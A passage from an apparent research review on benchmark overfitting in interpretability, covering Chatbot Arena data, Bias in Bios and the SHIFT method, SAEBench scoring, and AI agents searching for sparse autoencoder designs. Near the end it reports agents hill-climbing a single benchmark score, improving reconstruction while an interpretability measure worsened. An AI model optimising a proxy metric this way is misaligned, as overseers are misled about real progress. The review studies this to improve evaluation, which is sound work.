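The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. To test the effect of this data, they trained one model without it and another on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, was 23.5 per cent for the first model and 49.9 per cent for the second. The experiment shows how much a company could gain from Arena data, but it did not measure any company's actual gain. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

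### Why rankings often survive

The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that heavy reuse had caused so little overfitting. Part of the answer is that lower scores on new data need not come from overfitting at all. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which a classifier has a skill *s* and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its accuracy is then

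$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the average difficulty rises, every classifier loses accuracy but their ranking stays the same. For example, a rise that takes a weaker classifier from 93.3 to 84.1 per cent would take a stronger one from 97.7 to 93.3. The stronger classifier loses less, as the stronger real classifiers did. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

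It does not explain why years of tuning did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without intending to. If they build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, they ignore most of the small differences that come from chance.

Another possible explanation, given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that researchers try only a narrow range of models. Similar classifiers make mistakes on the same images, and these shared mistakes do little to change the classifiers' ranking. Recht and colleagues saw many shared mistakes on CIFAR-10 but found little evidence to favor this explanation over the Ladder.

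A reused test set may also be harder to overfit when it has many classes, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guesses reveal much less about its labels than they would on a two-class test.

Rankings are also more reliable when all competitors tune on the test set to a similar degree. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, such tuning left the order almost unchanged when everyone did it, but often changed the order when only one competitor did. The memorised arithmetic problems and the private testing on Chatbot Arena likewise gave some competitors an advantage over others. The results from ImageNet and Kaggle are therefore reassuring mainly for contests in which all competitors have tuned about equally hard.

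### How far the comparison extends to interpretability

ImageNet and most of the Kaggle competitions had thousands of test examples. An interpretability suite may have thousands of sentences too, but they usually belong to a handful of tasks. The number of sentences determines how precisely the suite measures a tool's performance on those tasks, but the number of tasks matters far more if the developer claims that the tool will work on new ones.

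Consider a comparison of two tools on *T* tasks with *n* sentences each. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the first tool's true advantage from task to task, and σ_E the standard deviation of the measured advantage from sentence to sentence. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error of the average advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{Tn}}$$

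With eight tasks of 1,000 sentences each, a σ_T of 6 percentage points and a σ_E of 40, the standard error is 2.17 points. A hundred times as many sentences would reduce it only to 2.12, while eight more tasks would reduce it to 1.53. A developer who picks the top scorer among twenty equally good designs would overestimate its advantage on new tasks by about 4 points, if the designs' strengths vary independently across tasks, and adding sentences would hardly reduce that error.

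The general guarantee is useless with so few tasks. For twenty designs fixed in advance and eight tasks scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound allows an error of 0.65. Suite makers also choose tasks partly because the answers are known, so the tasks are not a random sample and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The Kaggle competition with recordings from seven people had the same weakness, but it is imperfect evidence because its organisers also divided the data by person instead of at random.

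A smaller field of competitors should reduce overfitting, since fewer people are searching for designs that happen to suit the tasks. The busiest Kaggle competition scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions, far more than the published results on any interpretability suite. But published results do not show how many designs a team tried privately. At Karvonen's estimate of about a dollar for six modest SAEs, one team could test hundreds. A small field also makes unequal tuning more likely. If a team tunes its own tool on the suite for months but runs rival tools with default settings, the comparison resembles the one in which 18 of 40 designs overtook a rival.

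Many interpretability suites lack a separate test split, which increases the risk of overfitting. Kaggle achieved its good record while limiting how often competitors could submit and hiding private scores until the end. Fully public suites have neither safeguard. Many interpretability tasks also have only two classes, such as whether or not a text mentions a concept, so they lack the protection that ImageNet may get from having 1,000.

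SAEs trained on the same activations with slightly different settings will probably share many errors, so their ranking should be fairly stable. An SAE and a black-box tool are likely to share fewer errors because they work in very different ways.

Leaked answers are a smaller concern for an SAE, which is normally trained on general text and not on the suite's answers. They could matter more in auditing games where a language model acts as the investigator. If the investigator's training data included a paper describing the planted behaviours, it might guess the right one without learning anything from the tool it was using.

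Nobody appears to have rebuilt an interpretability suite the way Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. A researcher could create new tasks with the original procedure, then score old and new tools on both the original and the new tasks. If every tool's score dropped by a similar amount, that might only mean the new tasks were harder. Adaptive overfitting would be more likely if scores dropped more for tools tuned on the suite than for comparable tools whose developers had never used it.

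## Bias in Bios: one profession and gender dataset as a standard test

Three of SAEBench's eight scores use Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies. The dataset was created to study gender bias in recruiting software. Interpretability researchers later used it to test whether a tool can remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, and the test was easier than they had expected.

### The original dataset

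*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied how gender affects classifiers that predict a person's occupation. The researchers searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This produced 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens. The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, which the classifier is not given. The gender label, recorded only as male or female, comes from the pronouns.

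A simple classifier that checked which words occur in a biography recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons but 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6 per cent of those the classifier got right. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would have made the existing imbalance worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". The gaps between men and women shrank, but some large ones remained. Classifiers trained to predict gender from the remaining text were 65.5 to 68.2 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Words like "husband" and "women" still indicated gender, and so many others correlated with it that deleting them all was not feasible. The biographies thus contain an obvious gender cue in a few common words and a fainter one spread through the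 rest of the text.

### SHIFT and the worst case

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used the dataset to test SHIFT, a method in which a person removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by switching off latents. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied entirely on gender would score 100% on the training set and 50% on the test set. Most other remedies need some training examples that separate the cue from the label, such as male nurses, and this training set had none.

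The classifier was a probe on the activations of Pythia 70M, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for many parts of the model and applied SHIFT as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training set would change if each latent were zero, and keep the most influential latents. There were 67.
2. Read texts that activate each latent and decide whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including one for female-related words in biographies of women. They kept others, such as one for "RN" and "nurse".
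3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased training set while those latents stay off.

The table gives test set results in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
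|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck method describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. SHIFT clearly outperformed it and, with retraining, also matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They did not test the simplest alternative, editing the biographies.

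### A few words are enough

In an appendix, Marks and colleagues note that many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names. Volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers, found the most influential ones easier to interpret than latents picked at random, giving them an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, against 52.8 for the random ones.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the professor and nurse test with SAEs on the embeddings and five layers, which raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent. The embedding SAE alone raised it to 86 per cent. An embedding is the vector for a token before the model has processed any context, so a latent there can respond to "she" or "Mrs" but not to anything that depends on the surrounding words.

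Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had switched off came from the embeddings, and critics of the experiment then tested these separately from the other 45. Switching off only the ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent, and 72.3 per cent for the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 per cent, and 58.5 per cent for the worst group.

The critics also tried the task without an SAE, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the biased training set. The probe was 93.7 per cent accurate overall and 89.2 per cent accurate on the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. With a different language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7 per cent after the same deletions, so telling professors from nurses takes little more than a list of the words in each biography.

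The comparison with SHIFT depends on which layer the probe uses. Deleting the words gave 93.7 per cent on layer 1 but only 86.5 per cent on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, where SHIFT with retraining gave 93.1 per cent. SHIFT might also do better on layer 1. Even so, deleting a short list of words and choosing a suitable layer could produce an unbiased classifier for this task.

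This is consistent with the finding that deleting such words leaves gender information behind, because the remaining information is weak, while the difference between professors and nurses is easy to detect. A classifier that can use both will probably rely mostly on profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues also set a harder standard by looking for gaps between men and women in each of 28 occupations.

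### Whether SHIFT works and whether anyone needs it

One of SHIFT's developers accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but argued that the experiment was still a useful test of whether switching off latents would remove enough gender information to stop the classifier from using it. It did, so the method worked as intended. Whether people need SHIFT also depends on how it compares with simpler methods, and here it had no advantage.

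SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. The developer therefore found it shaky to argue that word deletion would fail on subtler cues while nothing suggests that SHIFT would. SHIFT also works without embedding latents, but the developer called this very weak evidence that it would work more generally, and suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on other tasks. This caution seems right, because latents in later layers can also respond mainly to pronouns.

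SHIFT may have one advantage over deleting words, because someone who inspects latents might discover which cue to remove, while someone who deletes words must already know. In 2024 Marks and colleagues wrote that SHIFT removes unwanted signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". In the 2025 conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues instead emphasise that it works without data that isolate those signals. The developer who answered the critics was unsure that interpretability helps people discover such cues, and was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known cue without labelled examples that separate it from the intended signal.

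The value of that ability depends on how often such examples are unobtainable. One sceptic doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as they now put into interpretability. Another pointed out that Marks and colleagues had interpreted the latents using a large general text collection, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. SHIFT may therefore have benefited from unlabelled text that separates gender from profession. The developer expected that the biased biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the latents.

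### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs, which SAEBench calls spurious correlation removal (SCR). It starts with a probe trained on biased data, as before. But SAEBench does not ask a person to judge the latents. It trains a second probe to predict the unwanted cue, such as gender, and gives each latent an attribution score:

$$I_a = (d_a \cdot p)\,(\bar{a}_{\mathrm{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{neg}})$$

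Here *d_a* is the latent's direction in the SAE's dictionary and *p* is the second probe's list of weights, so their product measures how strongly the latent shifts the probe's output towards one answer. The other factor is the difference in the latent's average activation between the two groups, such as biographies of women and of men. A latent scores highly only if it both affects the probe and is more active for one group.

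The procedure switches off the latents with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and measures the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data. SAEBench's main results use 20 latents. The final score is

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where *A*_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, *A*_abl is its accuracy with the latents off, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the probe has become as accurate as the directly trained one. Applied to the original experiment, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The ten embedding latents alone would score about 0.76.

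SHIFT was distinctive because Marks and colleagues chose latents without gender labels, whereas SCR uses such labels to find them. A high SCR score therefore shows that the SAE represents a known cue with a small number of latents, but it does not show whether a person could have recognised the cue by inspecting those latents.

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) also tested versions in which a language model checked whether each latent was related to the relevant concept. Scores with and without this check had a correlation of 0.81, which supports leaving it out for speed. But the check was imprecise, since the language model's agreement with human labels was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

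The concept removed in the test also depended on the model. On Pythia 70M, the biased probes relied mostly on gender, so removing gender made them better at predicting profession. On Gemma-2-2B, they relied mostly on profession. For professors and nurses, the biased probe's answers matched profession 86 per cent of the time and gender 64 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues therefore removed profession instead, which raised the match with gender to as much as 83 per cent and lowered the match with profession to 65 per cent. This still tests whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but it is further from the practical problem that motivated SHIFT, because nobody would want an occupation classifier to rely more on gender.

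They also had to adjust the task to get informative scores. Gemma probes trained in large batches picked up hardly any gender signal, so there was little to remove. Smaller batches produced a more even mixture of profession and gender signals. They also chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe could reach at least 60 per cent accuracy on both labels. These are reasonable ways to make differences between SAEs visible, but they favour cases where both concepts are easy to read from the activations.

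### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide, while targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset with several classes. TPP trains one probe for each class, finds the latents that contribute most to each probe, and switches off one class's latents at a time. If the SAE is good, this should lower the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting the others.

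Let *A_j* be the ordinary accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A_{i,j}* its accuracy when the latents for class *i* are off. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues write both differences in the opposite order, which would give good SAEs negative scores. The form above matches their explanation that higher scores are better.

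For example, suppose there are only two classes, and the probes have these accuracies:

| Latents switched off | Dentist probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Dentist | 70% | 93% |
| Attorney | 94% | 75% |

Switching off a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy by 25 points for dentists and 20 for attorneys, an average of 22.5. Switching off the other class's latents lowers it by 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5. The TPP score is the difference, 21 points or 0.21. If both probes had depended on the same latents, all four drops would have been similar and the score would have been close to zero.

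### One corpus behind several scores

SCR and TPP both use Bias in Bios and a collection of Amazon product reviews. In the reviews, product category takes the place of profession and the reviewer's sentiment takes the place of gender. The SAEBench versions use the following classes:

| Score | Bias in Bios | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | Professor/nurse, architect/journalist, surgeon/psychologist, attorney/teacher | Software/electronics, books/recorded music, toys/industrial goods, office products/pet supplies |
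| TPP | Accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker | Electronics, musical instruments, mobile phones, toys, industrial goods |

SAEBench's sparse probing score, which measures how well a few latents can classify text, also uses tasks from both collections. Its 35 tasks cover professions, product categories, sentiment, news topics, human languages and programming languages.

An SAE that happens to represent occupations well can therefore gain on all three scores. If a new design improves all of them, that is weaker evidence of general progress than improvements on three unrelated datasets would be. The Amazon reviews add some variety, but they may share the biographies' weakness. Words such as "album" and "disappointed" are strong clues to a review's product and sentiment, so an SAE could score well there too with latents for individual words.

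### Cues that are spread out or unknown

Switching off a few latents works well when those latents carry most of the cue. In the professor and nurse test, switching off ten embedding latents raised accuracy from about 62 to 86 per cent. If a cue were spread evenly over 400 latents, switching off 20 would remove only 5 per cent of its direct influence on a linear probe. A clinic's writing style might be spread out in this way, with small contributions from sentence length, punctuation and preferred abbreviations. A person inspecting those latents one by one could easily judge each one harmless.

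The same biographies could support a harder test. Researchers could first delete names, pronouns and titles, then choose occupations for which the remaining gender information still affects the classifier. Any further improvement from SHIFT would be evidence that it can remove subtler gender cues than those words.

The original experiment was also an easy test of whether people can find an unknown cue. Marks and colleagues had built the gender cue into the training set, so they knew about it when they judged the latents. Gender is also easy to recognise and plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A fairer test would give the latents to people who did not know the cue, and would include some classifiers with no planted cue to see how often the judges removed something useful.

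The cases that most concern safety researchers are even harder. Marks and colleagues mention language models trained on human feedback, where good behaviour and behaviour that the human overseer approves of may earn the same reward. For example, a latent that is active when a model agrees with a user might help the model give correct answers or merely flattering ones, and a researcher might not be able to tell which from example texts. The critics of the Bias in Bios test proposed working on such problems directly, for instance by using SHIFT to build better deception detectors or to make models flatter their users less.

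### Testing what else the removal damages

A broader test should also check what else a model loses when its bias is removed. In the professor and nurse experiment, a fall in gender accuracy counted as success because the classifier had no legitimate use for gender. But a general-purpose language model sometimes needs gender information, for example to work out whom a name refers to.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce stereotypes in a language model without damaging its ability to recognise demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to match each one with a gender, a race or, for professions only, a level of education. They measured how often the model's answers agreed with the labels for the 400 names, and how far its answers for the 41 professions departed from an even split between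 genders or races. They compared the answers about education with US labour statistics.

They then switched off 100 latents per layer. One method picked the latents with the most influence on the model's answer, and another picked those whose activity correlated most with a demographic label. Removing influential latents reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognize names. In one case, bias fell by 6 per cent and accuracy on names rose by 0.75 per cent. For education, removing influential latents made the bias worse, and choosing latents by correlation worked better.

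A tool that did well only on gender and profession could therefore have misled researchers about how to treat education. Shan and Mueller's test also makes it harder to succeed by erasing a demographic concept, since the model would then do worse on names. But they still chose the cues in advance and used short lists of words, so their results provide little evidence about unknown cues or cues that run through a whole text. An even split is also a debatable standard for professions, because a model can approach it by answering at random.

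## SAEBench and its use in choosing sparse autoencoder designs

SCR and TPP are two of the eight scores in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues used the suite to compare over 200 SAEs of seven designs. The design that did best on most scores was slightly worse than competing designs at reconstruction. Since then, other developers have reported SAEBench scores for their own designs, and AI agents have begun to search for designs that score well on this suite and similar ones.

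### The eight scores

- **Loss recovered:** how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** how accurately a language model can tell which of 14 texts activate a latent, given a machine-written description of it.
- **Sparse probing:** how well the one, two or five most relevant latents classify a text, for example by topic.
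- **Feature absorption:** how far latents for specific words take over the work of a general latent, such as one for "starts with S".
- **RAVEL:** whether copying some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning:** whether forcing some latents to negative values makes the model fail questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects.
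- **SCR:** how much of a probe's bias disappears when a few latents are off.
- **TPP:** whether switching off one class's latents harms only that class's probe.

Several of these scores depend on details of how the suite's makers defined them. For absorption, a probe finds the direction in the activations that represents "starts with S". If the main latents for that letter contribute 3 units along this direction on the token "snake", and other latents contribute 1, the token's absorption is 1/4. In the trial release of December 2024, another latent counted only if it supplied at least 40 per cent of the letter's signal. The published version dropped this minimum because Karvonen and colleagues had noticed that several latents often share the absorbed part.

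The unlearning score is already the best of many attempts. In the procedure Karvonen and colleagues described in December 2024, they try many combinations of three settings, keep those that leave accuracy on other subjects above 99 per cent, and report the lowest biology accuracy among them.

The SAEs come in three dictionary sizes (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Half take their input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and half from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 in all. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences in score.

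### When Matryoshka SAEs do better

The design that stood out is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, it has to reconstruct each activation several times, using larger and larger parts of its dictionary. If the parts contain the first $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ latents, the main term of the loss is

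$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone.

This discourages absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general "starts with S" latent might be among the first 128 and the "snake" latent among the last few thousand. Leaving the general latent off for "snake" would then worsen the reconstruction from the first 128 latents. However, the early latents must work for several reconstructions at once, which makes the full reconstruction slightly less accurate.

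On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but they ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction at an L0 below 100. SAEBench often did not distinguish between the five designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction.

The advantage depends on three conditions:

- **L0:** Above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead. The best results on sparse probing with a single latent came from 65,536-latent SAEs of the basic ReLU design at an L0 above 200.
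- **Dictionary size:** The lead is clearest with 65,536 latents and may shrink or vanish with fewer. As dictionaries grew, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Switching off 20 latents affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the other designs still got worse with size when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed.
- **Base model:** The SCR advantage on Gemma-2-2B is absent on Pythia-160M.

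Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference between base models to the smaller model's weaker representations of professions, demographics and spelling, so they use Gemma for their main comparisons. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it looks doubtful for at least one pair of professions. The probe that Marks and colleagues trained on balanced data distinguished professors from nurses with 93 per cent accuracy on Pythia 70M, an even smaller model. A developer with only Pythia results would have had much less reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE.

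Training details can also reverse a ranking. In December 2024 Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They think the earlier result came from many dead latents, which are never active.

### Tuning on the scores that serve as evidence

Karvonen and colleagues recommend SAEBench both for tuning training settings and for comparing finished designs. Either use is reasonable by itself, but a developer who uses the same scores for both risks adaptive overfitting.

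SAEBench splits some of its data, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each sparse probing task. The test examples show whether a probe has overfitted, but they are the same for every SAE design, so a developer can still select designs that happen to do well on them. The scores are also deterministic by design, which makes comparisons reproducible but can hide noise, because a score that was high by luck will be just as high when the developer runs the evaluation again.

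Karvonen and colleagues warn against merging the eight scores into one, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. TPP scores, for example, tend to improve at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores do not. Keeping the scores separate gives readers more information, but it also gives developers more results to choose from when deciding what to emphasise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise developers to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and compare them with similarly trained SAEs of competing designs. This makes it harder to present one SAE's lucky result as evidence of a better design. It helps less if the test examples happen to favour the design, since they will probably favour it at neighbouring L0 values too.

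### Counting the choices in one search

SAEBench can produce at least 20 headline numbers for each SAE. Loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, RAVEL and unlearning give one each. Sparse probing gives three, for one, two and five latents. SCR and TPP give six each, one for each number of latents removed (5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500).

Suppose a developer invents a new penalty and tries it at eight strengths, training four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at each strength, with L0 targets of 20, 40, 80 and 160. Evaluating all 32 SAEs would take about 59 hours on one ordinary graphics card, at the 110 minutes per SAE that Karvonen and colleagues measured. She can then average the results over L0 from 20 to 200 or from 40 to 200, both of which appear in the SAEBench paper. The table counts the comparisons she could make with a single rival design, first in this search and then in a larger one.

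| Choice | Options | Possible comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the penalty | 8 | 8 |
| Headline score, including number of latents | 20 | 160 |
| L0 range | 2 | 320 |
| Dictionary size | 2 | 640 |
| Base model | 2 | 1,280 |
| Layer | 2 | 2,560 |
| Training checkpoint | 2 | 5,120 |

The first three choices already allow 320 comparisons. If the new design is no better than its rival, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing advantage by luck, then on average 16 of them will show one. Many of the comparisons are closely related, which doesn't change this average but means the lucky results will tend to come in groups. If the design scores well on SCR with 10 latents removed, it will probably score well with 20 too, and the developer may mistake the second result for independent confirmation.

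The larger search would require 256 SAEs, about as many as the SAEBench team trained. The extra checkpoint requires no additional training, and it is tempting to use because many scores reach most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million tokens.

Published papers use different settings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the original headline settings, removing 20 latents for SCR and TPP and using one latent for sparse probing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) removes between 2 and 100 latents, while the original range is 5 to 500. Neither choice is suspicious, but readers cannot assume that papers share one standard setting.

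### How later designs use the scores

Several developers have focused on absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary SAE training encourages it. Suppose a general feature has strength 1 in 100 texts, and a more specific feature has strength 1 in 10 of those texts. With a separate latent for each feature, the usual penalty on the sum of activations is 100 + 10 = 110. If the specific latent absorbs the general feature in those 10 texts, its activation there is √2, and the penalty falls to 90 + 10√2, or about 104.

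Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed across texts. For each pair of latents with similar directions, it sums each latent's squared activations, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two results. In the same example, the penalty is √100 + √10, or 13.2, for separate latents and √90 + √20, or 14.0, for absorption, so it is lower when the latents stay separate. This holds only when the features' relative strengths meet a condition, which Jin and colleagues found was met in 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorption cases. They report less absorption without a loss in reconstruction quality.

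A design meant to reduce absorption should improve the absorption score, and because the penalty does not refer to spelling, the gain could extend to other features. But SAEBench tests absorption only on the first letters of words, so a developer who used that score to set the penalty's strength might choose a value that works best for letters.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this problem by measuring absorption on families of concepts as well as on first letters. This is closer to a test on new tasks, but it would be a held-out test only if the developers had fixed the design before looking at the concept families.

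The range of L0 values tested also matters. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces KronSAE, in which a latent can be active only if two preliminary latents are both active. It reports three absorption measures on Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of 8, 16, 32 and 64. Compared with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, KronSAE tends to improve two of the measures and leaves the third about the same. The results cover several versions of the design, which is more informative than showing only the best one. But two of the four L0 values are below the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, and none is in the upper half of that range.

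Developers also leave out some scores. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses SAEBench tasks but omits the automated interpretability score because other researchers have questioned its reliability. Such a reason is most convincing when developers decide on it before seeing their own design's score.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) separates tuning from measurement more clearly. It reports RAVEL scores and sparse probing results on 113 tasks, both averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The L0 values came from a pilot run with a sixth seed, so a lucky run could not both set the L0 and contribute to the final result. In one group of SAEs, the RAVEL score averaged 0.717 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. If the pilot used the same tasks, however, the chosen L0 could still suit them unusually well, because new seeds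 do not protect against overfitting to the tasks.

SAEBench also affects which designs developers start from. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on Matryoshka SAEs partly because of their results on sparse probing, targeted concept removal and SCR. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but if some of the advantage is specific to the biographies and product reviews used in those tests, later designs may inherit an advantage that does not extend to other text.

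Other benchmarks provide only limited confirmation of SAEBench's results. *CE-Bench* (2025) validates its interpretability score partly by comparing it with SAEBench, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that SAEBench is right. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more independent evidence by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from about 16,000 known directions. Matryoshka SAEs again did best, but the artificial data deliberately include general features with more specific ones beneath them, the kind of structure that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to capture.

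### AI agents that search for better designs

An AI agent can try many more designs than a person, but it usually needs a single score to optimize. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of SynthSAEBench's developers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better designs on that benchmark. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote up the result. The score was F1, which measures how closely the latents' activity matches that of the true features. The best earlier SAE had scored 0.88. Claude raised this to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the developer. The final score equalled that of a probe trained with the correct answers.

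One of Claude's own ideas was to have the encoder revise its choice of latents. The SAE makes a first reconstruction, computes the error, and uses 30 per cent of the resulting correction to choose its latents again. The developer found that more than three such rounds increased the share of variance in the activations that the SAE explained but made its latents match the true features less well.

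The developer then tested the improvements on language models with SAEBench but could not show a clear benefit. The new encoder seemed to fail at the 30 per cent setting, and the scores often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell. He estimated that a proper test of one change could cost over $1,000. He suspected that Claude had "hill-climbed a bit too much" on the one artificial model, and planned to build others with different properties.

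The SAEBench results do not confirm that suspicion, though it is reasonable. The changes might help on language models by too little for SAEBench to detect, or the artificial activations might differ too much from real ones for the improvement to carry over. Luck with particular test examples is probably a minor problem, since the synthetic benchmark can generate as many activations as needed. The greater risk is that the changes suit only one set of artificial features.

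In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search at Sakana AI. They gave 14 combinations of language models and agent software 20 rounds of research each to improve a TopK SAE, using an evaluation based on SAEBench. The goal was better reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, without harming the behaviour of the language model under study or leaving latents unused.

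In the result that Lange and colleagues highlight, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 also built an encoder that refines its choice of latents in several steps. Its reconstruction error on held-out data was 28.8 to 53.8 per cent lower than that of comparable SAEs, but training took about 40 times as long. A score for targeted changes to features got worse, and they conclude that the better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability. They highlighted this result because an AI reviewer rated its write-up the highest of the 14, so the other searches may have produced smaller gains.

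In both searches, repeated refinement by the encoder improved reconstruction while another measure of the latents got worse. This looks like a Goodhart effect. Testing on held-out activations alone would not have revealed it, because reconstruction improved on new data too. The researchers noticed it because they also checked a score more directly related to the latents.

Nobody appears to have measured how much overfitting inflates SAEBench scores when an AI agent or a human developer searches for better designs. Lange and colleagues' held-out data guard against designs that score well on the search data by chance, but they do not show whether the new SAE would do better on other interpretability tasks. To measure the inflation, researchers could save the leading design after every round of a search and score each one on new tasks not used in the search. If scores kept rising on the original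 tasks but levelled off on equally sensitive new ones, the later gains would probably be specific to the suite.

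## How reliably SAEBench ranks sparse autoencoders

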